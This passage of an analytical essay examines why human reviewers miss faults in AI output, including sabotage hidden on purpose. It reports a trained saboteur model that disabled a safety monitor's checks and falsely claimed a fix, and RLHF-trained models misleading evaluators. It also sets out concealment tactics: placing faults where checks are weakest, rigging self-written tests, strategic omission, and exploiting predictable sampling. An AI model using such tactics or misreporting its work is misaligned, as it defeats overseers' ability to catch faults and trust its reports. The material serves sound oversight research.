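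A calculation shows how far the two explanations are compatible. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of faults and wrongly flag 5% of sound items. They start to daydream through 30% of items and approve those automatically. Their hit rate falls to 63% and their false-alarm rate to 3.5%. The criterion c rises from 0.2 to 0.7, as it would if they had become more reluctant to flag items, but d′ also falls, from 2.9 to 2.1.

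Daydreaming alone should also have produced a clear fall in d′, which Caruso and colleagues did not find. Dewis and colleagues conclude that rarity probably has some direct effect too. The balance between daydreaming and this direct effect may differ from task to task, since someone searching for a T among Ls for the thousandth time has more reason to daydream than a radiologist reading a patient's scan.

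### What restored detection

According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to stop people missing rare targets, including forcing them to respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that improved detection was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback. The bursts also increased false alarms, as one would expect if they made people readier to report a target.

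Incentives helped somewhat. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when targets carried unequal rewards than when the rewards were equal. But when reward and prevalence pulled in different directions, prevalence had the stronger influence. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* says that searchers have little voluntary control over the prevalence effect and can't overcome it just by reminding themselves that the search is important.

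The largest field test comes from people who label images for training AI systems. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) begins with data from earlier experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous "blast" cells and non-cancerous ones. When one cell in ten was a blast, the students missed 51.1% of the blasts on average, and the miss rate fell as blasts became more common. The students received no feedback during the main task, but they knew in advance what proportion of blasts to expect.

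Because the students missed more than half of the blasts, taking a majority vote among several students made things slightly worse. If each student has a 48.9% chance of recognising a blast, independently of the others, the chance that at least two out of three recognise it is 48.4%. Flagging a cell when anyone objects would catch more blasts but also produce more false alarms. How an organisation combines its reviewers' judgements can matter as much as how many reviewers it has.

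Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 labellers on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images. One image in three had a known answer, which the labeller saw after responding, and these images determined the prizes. The other images needed labels, and 20% of them showed blasts. Among the images with known answers, 20% showed blasts for some labellers and 50% did for others.

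When blasts made up 20% of the feedback images, individual labellers missed roughly 35% to 40% of the blasts in the images that needed labels and wrongly flagged 10% to 15% of the other cells. They had no time limit, so a lack of time doesn't explain these errors. When blasts made up 50% of the feedback images, labellers missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, although the images that needed labels were the same.

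The labellers' expectations had probably changed, but so had their incentives. A labeller who always answers "not a blast" is right 80% of the time when 20% of the scored images are blasts, but only half the time when half of them are. The experiment can't separate the effects of expectations and incentives, though an organisation that wants to use the remedy may not need to separate them.

Another remedy required no further review of the images. Some labellers gave a probability instead of a yes or no. Epping and colleagues used the images with known answers to adjust each person's probabilities, then averaged nine people's adjusted probabilities for each image. The averages were far too low. In one example, about 75% of the images that the group rated between 29% and 43% likely to be blasts were blasts.

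A second adjustment, to the group's averages, corrected for this. Labellers who had received the 20% feedback then missed about 9% of blasts, with a false-alarm rate of about 3%. Groups that gave yes-or-no answers under the same feedback missed 28%. Telling the labellers to look harder would have addressed the wrong problem, because they had already found much of the evidence needed to identify the blasts they were missing but had not treated it as enough.

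Organisations often add known faults to the items under review to keep reviewers alert, with uneven results. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that known targets followed by feedback reduced misses, but the benefit depended on how often people saw that kind of target, so practice at finding Ts did not help much with finding Os. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

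### Errors that are hard to see although nobody hid them

Even with all of these remedies, reviewers would still miss some honest errors. A language model produces text that resembles the text it learned from, so its mistakes often resemble correct statements. A wrong dose, a misremembered court ruling or a function that fails only on leap days can appear in the same confident style as everything around it. Nobody has disguised the error, but no bad grammar or odd formatting alerts the reviewer to it.

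Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted by American Banker, argues that experts use familiar patterns to judge work quickly. When an AI system's output has the right structure, plausible conclusions and a professional tone, an expert may accept it without further analysis. Fluency would lower a, because nothing prompts a closer look. It can also lower d, because the text alone may not reveal the error, and the reviewer would need the patient's notes, the court's judgment or a test with the right date to find it. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

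Having people review the same items twice can help distinguish chance lapses from errors that are hard to see. Suppose reviewers miss 10% of faults each time. If every miss is a momentary lapse, unrelated to the item, only 1% of the faults will go unnoticed in both reviews. If the misses occur because one fault in ten is beyond the reviewers' knowledge, they will miss the same 10% again.

In visual search, some misses are random and others recur. People miss 5% to 10% of clearly visible Ts among Ls, and Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, report that these misses are largely random. Missing a target once tended not to change the chance of missing it again in the same display. But *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* describes displays in which people missed the same target twice in 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% expected by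 chance. A second review works well against random misses, but it does much less for a fault that the next reviewer also can't recognise, whether that fault is honest or concealed.

### What rare sabotage would inherit

If AI systems sabotage their work only rarely, reviewers will face a severe form of the low-prevalence effect. How often a particular kind of fault occurs appears to matter, not only how often faults occur overall. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches for illegal items in a baggage-screening game. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. So an engineer who finds ordinary bugs every day could still be badly prepared for a kind of flaw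 that appears once in several thousand reviews.

Reviewers would also get little feedback about sabotage, though the effect of this is less clear. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial increases the shift in the criterion, because it keeps confirming that nothing was there. With less feedback, reviewers might therefore be somewhat more willing to flag problems. But the students who sorted blood cells missed half of the rare blasts without any feedback, apparently because they knew that blasts were rare. Reviewers who believe that AI systems almost never sabotage their work are in a similar position.

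Missed sabotage may also never come to light. A patient who receives ten times the right dose will probably fall ill, and the doctor may learn of her mistake, but a hidden flaw in a login system could go unnoticed for years while its approval counts as a success. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers falsely told people that they had missed targets, which made them more willing to report targets. Reviewers whose misses all count as correct approvals are misled in the opposite direction, into thinking they have missed nothing. They also never learn what sabotage looks like, which keeps d low.

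Rarity and poor feedback would also make it hard for reviewers to catch honest errors of an equally unusual kind. If sabotage is rarer than ordinary mistakes, that is a reason to expect reviewers to miss more of it under the same conditions, whether or not the AI system hides it well.

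## Why can a careful reviewer miss a fault hidden on purpose?

Even if the engineer is rested, has all afternoon to review one login system and knows that an AI agent might sabotage its work, he can miss the flaw, because concealment mainly lowers the revelation rate, d.

### Choosing the fault, the evidence and the gaps

Honest errors occur wherever the AI system happens to go wrong, so some are easy to see and others hard, but an agent hiding a flaw on purpose can choose where to put it. Suppose there are ten possible places, and a careful examination would reveal the flaw 5% of the time in the hardest place, 15% in the next hardest, and so on up to 95%. If an honest error is equally likely to occur in each place, its average d is 50%. An agent that knows all ten figures picks the place where d is 5%.

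This advantage depends on what the agent knows about the reviewer. If it could only tell the harder five places from the easier five, and picked one of the harder five at random, d would be 25%. If it knew nothing, d would be 50% again, however much harm it intended. An organisation can therefore raise d by keeping some of its checks private.

The evidence may also be false. The engineer can't see directly whether the login system is sound, so he relies on evidence such as test results, and here the agent wrote the tests. Suppose one system in ten is faulty and the tests pass for 95% of sound systems. If the faults are honest mistakes, the tests might also pass for 30% of faulty systems. A pass then lowers the probability of a fault from 10% to about 3%. If the agent has made sure that faulty systems pass as often as sound ones, the probability stays at 10%. Rereading the results won't help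 the engineer, because they look the same whether the system is sound or faulty, so he needs a test that the agent couldn't influence.

An AI system can hide a fault by leaving something out, without writing anything false. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of untruthfulness in language models, uses the word "paltering" for misleading people with literally true statements. Its example is a sales pitch that mentions an investment fund's strong past returns but not its high risks. A reviewer who checked every sentence of the pitch would find no errors.

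AI systems also leave things out by accident. Suppose one summarises nine of the ten trials of a drug, and three of the ten found a dangerous side effect. A trial dropped at random has a 30% chance of being one of those three, while a trial dropped to make the drug look safe would certainly be one of them. Either way, however carefully reviewers read the summary, they can discover the gap only by comparing it with an independent list of trials.

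### A fault placed where nobody looks

Most organisations can't examine everything an AI system produces, so they check a sample. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 of 1,000 items and recognises every fault in those 100, so d is 1. The chance of finding a fault then depends on how many there are, where they are and how the reviewer chooses the sample.

| Faults in the 1,000 items | How the reviewer chooses 100 items | Chance of meeting at least one fault |
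|---|---|---|
| 20, scattered at random | By any rule | 88% |
| 1, placed at random | By any rule | 10% |
| 1, placed where the reviewer predictably never looks | By the usual rule | 0% |
| 1, placed where the reviewer used never to look | At random | 10% |

With 20 scattered faults, each has about a 90% chance of escaping the sample, so the chance that all of them escape is about 0.9²⁰, or 12%. That chance is the same whether the reviewer picks 100 items at random or always checks the first 100. A predictable rule can therefore work well against honest errors for years without anyone noticing its weakness against deliberate concealment.

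If a concealer has learned the rule for choosing which 100 items to review, reading those items twice or bringing in a colleague won't help, because the fault is in an item outside that set. Choosing the items at random restores the 10% chance that the fault is among them.

A 10% chance is still poor. In a batch of 1,000 items, a reviewer needs to check about 140 at random for a 95% chance of including at least one of 20 scattered faults, but 950 if there is only one fault. Random checks are more useful against a concealer who has to succeed repeatedly. If an AI system places one fault in every monthly batch of 1,000, random samples of 100 have a 72% chance of including at least one within a year, compared with zero if the reviewer sticks to the predictable rule.

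A clean sample is also weaker evidence against a single fault than against widespread error. Suppose a company thinks a batch is equally likely to be sound or to contain 20 scattered faults. After a clean random sample, the probability of 20 faults falls from 50% to 11%. If the alternative is a single fault, the probability falls only to 47%. Auditing standards for company accounts treat fraud separately from error, partly because people who commit fraud try to conceal it.

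### Harmful intent without concealment

An AI system can hide something without intending harm, for example by covering up a failed step so that its work looks complete. It can also sabotage work with little or no effort to hide it, and that sabotage may be easy to find.

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested this in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to evade an audit. Two other versions had no sabotage training. An auditor then had to work out which of the five were saboteurs.

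Petri, an automated agent, first ran the models through simulated tasks. It produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions, scored them and summarised the results. Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge the models. He classified all five correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the other two.

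The automated agent's overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, the model that had learned from examples of sabotage meant to do as much damage as possible. The agent had nearly always flagged the other two saboteurs' bad behaviour in individual transcripts, but this evidence got lost when the agent combined thousands of transcripts, partly because even the two harmless models misbehaved erratically. Bowman found the evidence by reading some of the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour.

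An average can hide evidence like this. Suppose 20 of a model's 2,000 transcripts score 9 out of 10 for sabotage, and the rest score 2. The average is 2.07, close to a harmless model's 2, although anyone who opened the 20 transcripts would see the problem. The automated report missed two sabotaging models because it averaged their scores, which had little to do with how well they hid the sabotage.

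The saboteurs weren't completely open, though. The researchers had generated the training examples by instructing a model to sabotage Anthropic without mentioning the sabotage in its visible answers. In one audit transcript, a saboteur that was supposed to repair a crashing safety monitor instead disabled the monitor's checks and reported that it had fixed the problem. The report was misleading, but Bowman could still read the changes to the code.

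Some features of the test made his task easier than a real audit might be. He knew he was looking for saboteurs, and the models also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave him more chances to catch them. But the harmless models also misbehaved, which made his task harder. Treutlein and colleagues say the automated agent would have succeeded alone if the comparison had been with the ordinary public version of the model. They did not test saboteurs that hide their aims, behave well when they recognise a test, or limit themselves to poor work that looks like honest mistakes.

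Hidden sabotage appears to be much harder to find. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), auditors did not do significantly better than chance at telling sabotaged research from honest research, even though they had 90 minutes and AI help and had been told to expect sabotage half the time. A human expert stood in for the AI, so the result is about what a skilled saboteur could hide, not how today's AI systems behave.

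### When training selects errors that people miss

Selection during training can also make faults hard to see, even if no one plans to deceive. Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and training makes answers with high predicted ratings more common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls positive human feedback a flawed proxy for good behaviour and warns that this training can lead to answers that are hard to check for correctness.

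Suppose half of a model's wrong answers are clumsy and half are convincing. Evaluators approve 10% of the clumsy ones and 70% of the convincing ones, or 40% overall. Training rewards approval, so clumsy errors become rarer. Once 90% of wrong answers are convincing, evaluators approve 64% of wrong answers, even though they are just as careful as before. This can happen without the model being aware that it is misleading anyone.

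Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this pattern in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using real evaluators. The models either answered questions about long passages and argued for their answers, or wrote programs. Training them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) raised evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. Evaluators also approved more of the wrong answers.

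| Task | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Laziness doesn't seem to explain the increase. Evaluators of the reading task used their full three minutes before and after training. Evaluators of the programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and ran slightly more tests, but made more mistakes. In the a × d model, a appears to have stayed about the same while d fell.

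However, the reading task provides little evidence about careful review. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. Nobody could properly check an argument against a passage of that length in three minutes. The programmers had up to ten minutes and could run the code, so their situation was closer to the engineer's.

#### The dispute over the training

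Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that the training was unrealistic. They found that the code for the reading task cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained. The reward models weren't given the passages at all. The model usually had no way to work out the right answer, and the reward models had no way to check it, so training could teach the model little besides sounding right. In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

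They then repeated the reading-task training with the general reward model, using full passages and a newer language model, among other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had fallen slightly while predicted ratings rose.

Their results don't show that the missing text alone caused the original problem. When they removed the text again but kept the other changes, the model learned little beyond guessing, yet the original pattern did not return, so the newer model or one of the other changes must also have mattered. The original finding looks fragile, for reasons that are only partly clear.

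*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original team. They say that cutting texts short is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate human evaluators who lack the time to check a long document.

If that comparison is right, inattentive review can produce faults that careful reviewers struggle to see. People who rate answers in a hurry reward convincing errors, and a model trained on their ratings then produces more of those errors for everyone else. A low value of a during training would lead to a low value of d later. One failure would therefore help cause the other, rather than being a milder or more severe version of it.

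Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human evaluators, and they accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. Their criticism mainly casts doubt on how often ordinary training produces models that mislead people. It gives less reason to doubt the finding that matters most for human review, which is that people approved more of the wrong answers from the models in the experiment.

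#### What later studies add

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues found a similar effect from training for immediate user satisfaction. Their models acted as shopping assistants to customers who could see only a product's price. The researchers counted how often a model claimed that a product had the feature the customer wanted.

| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
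|---|---|---|
| Product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| No information about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |

The model's estimates of what was true had not deteriorated in the same way, so Liang and colleagues interpret the change as growing indifference to the truth. This supports the idea that rewarding approval can make a model less truthful. But they tested small models and used another language model to classify the claims, so the result doesn't show whether people became worse at spotting errors. In any case, a customer who saw only the price couldn't have checked the claim.

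Selecting for persuasion also reduced accuracy in a much larger study of political conversations, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). For each turn, a reward model chose from at least 12 candidate replies the one it predicted would be most persuasive. With open-source language models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

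The falsehoods may not be what made the models persuasive, though. When the researchers told a model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. The most persuasive models tended to make more factual claims, and Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that the extra errors were a by-product of this. The study measured changes in political opinion, so it is only indirect evidence about reviewers checking work for faults.

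*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that an AI assistant persuaded participants who received no feedback 81% of the time when it argued for a true answer and 48% when it argued for a false one. Rewarding persuasion may therefore lead a model towards the truth if it can find the right answer. Chandna and colleagues' model became more accurate once it could read the whole passage. Convincing errors are a greater danger when the model can't find the right answer or the evaluators can't recognise it.

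#### Why the absence of a plan matters

Errors that training selects in this way are honest errors, because nobody is trying to hide them, but they may be as hard to see as errors hidden on purpose. Tools for catching saboteurs may not work on them. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a classifier used to detect signs of misbehaviour in a model's internal activity. It worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on the model trained for approval.

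Errors selected by training also won't adapt to a new test unless the developer retrains the model, whereas a system deliberately concealing faults could move them as soon as it learns about the test.

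## Does a warning of deception make reviewers catch more?

Suppose the hospital warns its doctors that somebody may have tampered with the system that drafts their letters. The doctor still has thirty letters to sign before her shift ends, but she may now compare every dose with her notes. If she does, she will catch the 50 mg dose that she would have missed an hour earlier.

Threat framing means telling reviewers that the work may come from someone or something trying to deceive them. If it raises the examination rate (a) enough, a hidden attack could get better review than an honest slip, which would reverse the ranking behind the a fortiori argument.

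A higher catch rate alone wouldn't show what the warning had changed. The worried doctor might only have lowered her criterion, so that she queries more right doses as well as more wrong ones. The warning might also teach her what tampering looks like, which would raise the revelation rate, d. Or it might focus her so much on doses that she overlooks a wrong name. To separate these effects, researchers have to count both false alarms and catches, with and without the warning. Each of the main experiments lacks some of these counts.

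Threat framing also goes further than the usual advice that AI systems make mistakes. *Confirmation bias* studied people who had only the usual advice. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answers, knew it was usually but not always right, and could check its claims online. After their research they were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. They had already looked into the answers, so telling them to look harder might not have helped. The experiment had no group that expected deception, so it doesn't show whether a stronger warning would have changed how people checked the answers.

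### Radiologists and fake X-rays

A study in *Radiology* comes closer to testing threat framing. Seventeen radiologists from six countries looked at 264 X-rays, half authentic and half generated by AI (RSNA, *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI*, 2026).

The radiologists first assessed the quality of 154 X-rays and gave diagnoses without knowing the purpose of the study. When the researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, only 41% mentioned AI-generated images. Once they knew that some of the X-rays were synthetic, they distinguished them from real ones with a mean accuracy of 75%.

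The 41% and 75% figures measure different things, so they can't be read as a rise from one to the other. The 41% is a share of people, seven of the 17 radiologists, according to the study's abstract, which Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists* reprints. The 75% is a share of images. *The Other Side of the Stethoscope*, an article on deepfakes in medicine, confuses the two and reports that the radiologists identified 41% of the synthetic images without prompting.

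Guessing also affects the two figures differently. A radiologist who tossed a coin for every X-ray would sort about half of them correctly, so 75% is midway between guessing and perfection. The open question about anything unusual has no such baseline. On that question, a radiologist who had noticed a few odd hands also counted the same as one who had noticed all 77 fakes.

If the radiologists made equally many mistakes on real and fake X-rays, their 75% accuracy means a hit rate of 75%, a false-alarm rate of 25% and a d′ of about 1.35. But they may have leaned towards calling X-rays fake. In *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?*, Hall (2026) quotes the study's lead author, Mickael Tordjman, as saying that one in five AI-generated X-rays went undetected. If that applies to the same images, the radiologists must also have called about 30% of the authentic X-rays fake.

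The study has no d′ from before the warning to compare with this one. The researchers could hardly have measured one with the same task, because asking whether an X-ray is fake is itself a warning. So the study shows how well forewarned radiologists could tell real X-rays from fake ones, but not how much the warning improved that ability.

The researchers generated the fakes with ChatGPT and with RoentGen, a model that makes chest X-rays, and did not design them to defeat these readers. Many had visible flaws. Bones were too smooth, spines too straight and lungs too symmetrical. A forger who knew that radiologists looked for these signs could try to remove them, and the 75% might then fall.

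Years of experience made no difference to accuracy, although specialists in bones and muscles did better than other radiologists. Individual scores on the ChatGPT images ranged from 58% to 92%. Everyone had received the same warning, so much of the variation probably comes from differences in what each person could recognise, which falls under d.

In two earlier studies, experts who knew they were looking for fakes did worse. *DeepFake knee osteoarthritis X-rays from generative adversarial neural networks deceive medical experts* reports an average accuracy of 61% among 15 radiologists and orthopaedic surgeons. In *Realistic High-Resolution Body Computed Tomography Image Synthesis*, ten readers whose only task was to detect fakes each judged 300 CT images, half of them synthetic, and got 59% right. They recognised 52% of the synthetic images and wrongly called 33% of the real ones fake, which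 gives a d′ of about 0.5.

### Scans altered to produce a wrong diagnosis

*CT-GAN* (2019) reports an experiment closer to deliberate concealment than a test with fake X-rays, which need not mislead anyone about a patient. Researchers used AI to add cancers to CT scans or remove them, then measured how often an altered scan led a radiologist to the wrong diagnosis. This measure works whether or not the radiologists are warned.

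| Alteration | Misled radiologists who knew nothing of the tampering | Misled radiologists who knew of it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer added | 99.2% | 70% |
| Cancer removed | 95.8% | 90% |

*Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021) summarises the experiment but gives different figures for the right-hand column, 60% and 87%. In both versions, the warning helped much more against added cancers than against removed ones.

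A likely reason is that an added cancer gives the radiologist something to inspect, while a removed cancer leaves what looks like healthy tissue, with no sign of which patch to distrust. One of the radiologists noticed a pattern that revealed several of the added cancers as fake.

Some of the gain may only be a change in criterion, with reviewers more willing to report tampering but no better at detecting it. The warned radiologists raised a significant number of false alarms and had little confidence in their decisions. Their accuracy was 61% for added cancers and 39% for removed ones. In a hospital, such a false alarm could mean dismissing a real cancer as a forgery, so greater suspicion could harm patients whose scans are genuine.

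The removed cancers fit the a × d model's prediction that attention can't make up for a very low d. So does Shenoy and colleagues' study, in which auditors expected sabotage and still couldn't reliably find it.

### Programmers who were looking for something else

A much simpler instruction had a much larger effect on code review. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 developers review 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code contained two security flaws. It copied the user's private details into a log file when the database returned an error, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break quickly.

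Braz and colleagues asked all the developers to take the review seriously. They told some, chosen at random, that the review was about security, and told others the same but also gave them a checklist.

| Instruction | Developers | Found the leak to the log | Found the weak algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Focus on security | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Focus on security, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
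| Focus on security, with a 7-item checklist for this code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(Braz and colleagues print 61% in the last cell, but their count is 28 of 41 developers, which is 68%.)

The reported eightfold increase is in the odds of finding a flaw. Developers without the security instruction found 8 of a possible 66 flaws (12%), while developers with only the instruction found 44 of 82 (54%), a rate about 4.4 times as high. In the invented example of tired reviewers, the warning that reversed the ranking multiplied the examination rate by 4.5. One sentence about security can therefore change catch rates by roughly the amount required for that reversal.

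Whether the ranking would reverse depends on how well the flaws are hidden. If concealment had cut the revelation rate to a third, the developers who focused on security would have caught about 18% of the flaws, more than the 12% that the others caught without concealment. If it had cut the rate to a fifth, they would have caught about 11%, slightly less than that 12%.

The result also varies with the flaw. Detection of the weak algorithm nearly tripled, so hiding it well enough to divide d by three would have cancelled the gain. Detection of the leak rose about fifteenfold, but only one developer in the comparison group had found it, so that factor is very uncertain. The instruction could have a large effect because the starting point was so low. A team that already examines half its items can at most double that rate.

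#### Attention, knowledge or willingness to comment

After the review, Braz and colleagues revealed the flaws and asked the developers why they had missed them. Those without the security instruction most often said they missed the leak because they were concentrating on something else. One had been thinking about the structure and readability of the code. For the weak algorithm, the most common explanation was a lack of knowledge or experience.

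Among developers who had the instruction but still missed the weak algorithm, most again blamed a lack of knowledge. We would expect this if d set the limit, because a developer who doesn't know that MD5 is unsafe won't see a problem however long they look at the name. People's explanations of their own mistakes are only rough evidence, especially once they have seen the answer, but these fit the pattern in the results.

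The checklists did not significantly improve detection, although both contained items that pointed to the two flaws. One developer who used a checklist considered MD5 during the review but judged it a good choice. The checklist could direct attention to the algorithm, but the developer still lacked the knowledge to recognize the flaw.

Part of the increase may also come from a shift in the criterion. Three developers without the security instruction said that finding the weak algorithm wasn't their responsibility. A developer who noticed MD5 but assumed a security team would deal with it might well have mentioned it if told that the review was about security. Braz and colleagues did not report how often developers flagged secure code as insecure, so nobody can calculate d′ from their results.

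The results also can't show whether the focus on security made people miss ordinary bugs, because the researchers had removed every problem from the code except the two flaws. Such an effect is plausible, since the developers who were checking readability had limited attention, and the instruction may have redirected it rather than increased it. To find out, researchers would have to plant both kinds of fault and compare the catch rates for each.

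Nobody had hidden the two flaws, and two professional security engineers found both before the experiment. The instruction named a kind of fault to look for and did not mention an adversary. A warning that an AI agent might be sabotaging its work is vaguer, because the sabotage could be a security hole, a corrupted file or a weakened test. The experiment is good evidence that reviewers can find much more when they know what to look for, but weaker evidence that telling them to distrust the author would have the same effect.

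### Does suspicion help people spot lies?

Psychologists have studied distrust of the author for decades by asking people to distinguish lies from truths. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. The judges were right 54% of the time on average, while guessing would usually have given 50%. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

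If a lie counts as a faulty item, the judges had a hit rate of 47% and a false-alarm rate of 39%. That gives a d′ and a c of about 0.2 each, so the judges could barely tell lies from truths and leaned towards believing people.

They were biased towards belief even though they knew their task was to detect lies, which is already a form of threat framing. Knowing this didn't make them accurate either. Professional experience doesn't seem to help. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, a later analysis by Bond and DePaulo found no advantage for experienced judges. The best individual scores were about 75%, no higher than the best scores expected from guessing.

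Bond and DePaulo left out experiments that trained the judges or gave them instructions to focus their attention, so their averages can't show whether making people more suspicious than they already were would improve their judgement. But they can show what would happen if suspicion changed only the criterion. If d′ stayed at 0.2 and suspicious judges recognised 60% of lies instead of 47%, they would also call 52% of truths lies, up from 39%.

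Their accuracy would still be 54%, because the experiments usually contain equal numbers of lies and truths, so the gain on one cancels the loss on the other. Outside the laboratory, the gain and loss might not cancel. If only one statement in ten is a lie, the trusting judges are right about 60% of the time and the suspicious ones 49%. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data with this problem in mind, since almost all studies in the field use a 50–50 split.

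Whether suspicion could do more than this depends on why people fail to detect lies. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) compares two explanations: people rely on the wrong signs, or few valid signs exist. Training could raise d if the first is right, but if the second is right, more suspicion won't help because there is little to detect.

People strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent, which would be a poor guide to whether a fluent AI system is lying. But most of the behaviours that researchers have examined have no reliable link with lying, and the rest have only a weak one. So the main effect of more suspicion would probably be that people call more statements lies.

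The comparison with reviewing AI output is limited, because Bond and DePaulo's judges had only a brief encounter with a stranger as evidence. An engineer who distrusts an AI agent can run the code, search its logs and write new tests. Distrust is much more useful when it leads the engineer to gather evidence that the agent doesn't control than when it only leads to rereading the agent's explanation.

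Bond and DePaulo describe a theory of face-to-face deception in which liars notice signs of doubt and adjust their behaviour. If an AI system could read the warning given to its reviewers, it might also hide its faults more carefully, or wait. The warning would then raise a and lower d at the same time.

### More suspicion without better detection

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested AI overseers and measured both sensitivity and criterion, which most of the human studies did not. Five language models checked restaurant recommendations from an AI assistant. Each recommendation had to meet several requirements, such as a low price and good service. Half of the recommendations broke one requirement, and in those cases the evidence always included a customer review that revealed the problem.

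The researchers varied how thoroughly the assistant claimed to have checked its own work. Some recommendations came without explanation, and others came with a step-by-step account. In the most elaborate version, the assistant claimed to have verified the requirement that a faulty recommendation broke.

| Account of the assistant's checks | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
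| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with the extra claim | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

With the reassuring accounts, the overseers surprisingly rejected more sound recommendations, while their sensitivity stayed roughly level. The small changes in d′ mean little, because the hit rate was so close to 100% that d′ depends partly on the statistical correction for extreme values. The fall in c is much clearer. Overall accuracy dropped from 80% to 70%, which on its own might suggest that the overseers had become worse at recognising errors.

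The overseers differed a great deal. One of Alibaba's Qwen models rejected 58% of sound recommendations when there was no account and 96% when there was the most elaborate one, whereas two of Anthropic's Claude models changed little. The Qwen model was also about as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it rightly accepted one, so a company couldn't have used its confidence to filter out false alarms.

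The overseers' stated reason for about 60% of the false alarms was that they couldn't tell which restaurant a customer review described. When Chen and colleagues labelled the reviews, this complaint disappeared and false alarms fell sharply. In three of the five models, though, false alarms still rose as the accounts became more detailed.

Chen and colleagues tested models, not people, and varied how detailed an explanation was rather than whether the reviewers were warned of deception. Any overseer that checked the evidence could also see the errors, so the experiment doesn't show how a warned engineer would do against a hidden flaw. It does show that a reviewer can become much more suspicious without getting better at spotting errors, and that when reviewers already catch nearly every error, almost all of the added suspicion is directed at sound work.

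Chen and colleagues also calculate that in a batch of 1,000 recommendations, half of them faulty, the detailed account would lead to 7 fewer missed errors and 105 more false alarms. They find it worthwhile only if a missed error is at least 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. A missed error in a restaurant booking surely isn't that harmful, but a missed flaw in a login system easily could be.

### When one item in a thousand is faulty

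Half the items were bad in the X-ray study, in Chen and colleagues' experiment and in most lie-detection research. The share would be far smaller in an organisation that fears rare sabotage. Suppose its warned reviewers check 100,000 items and do about as well as the radiologists, with a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 25%.

| Share of items that are faulty | Faulty items flagged | Sound items flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
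|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 37,500 | 12,500 | 75% |
| 1 in 10 | 7,500 | 22,500 | 25% |
| 1 in 100 | 750 | 24,750 | 2.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 75 | 24,975 | 0.3% |

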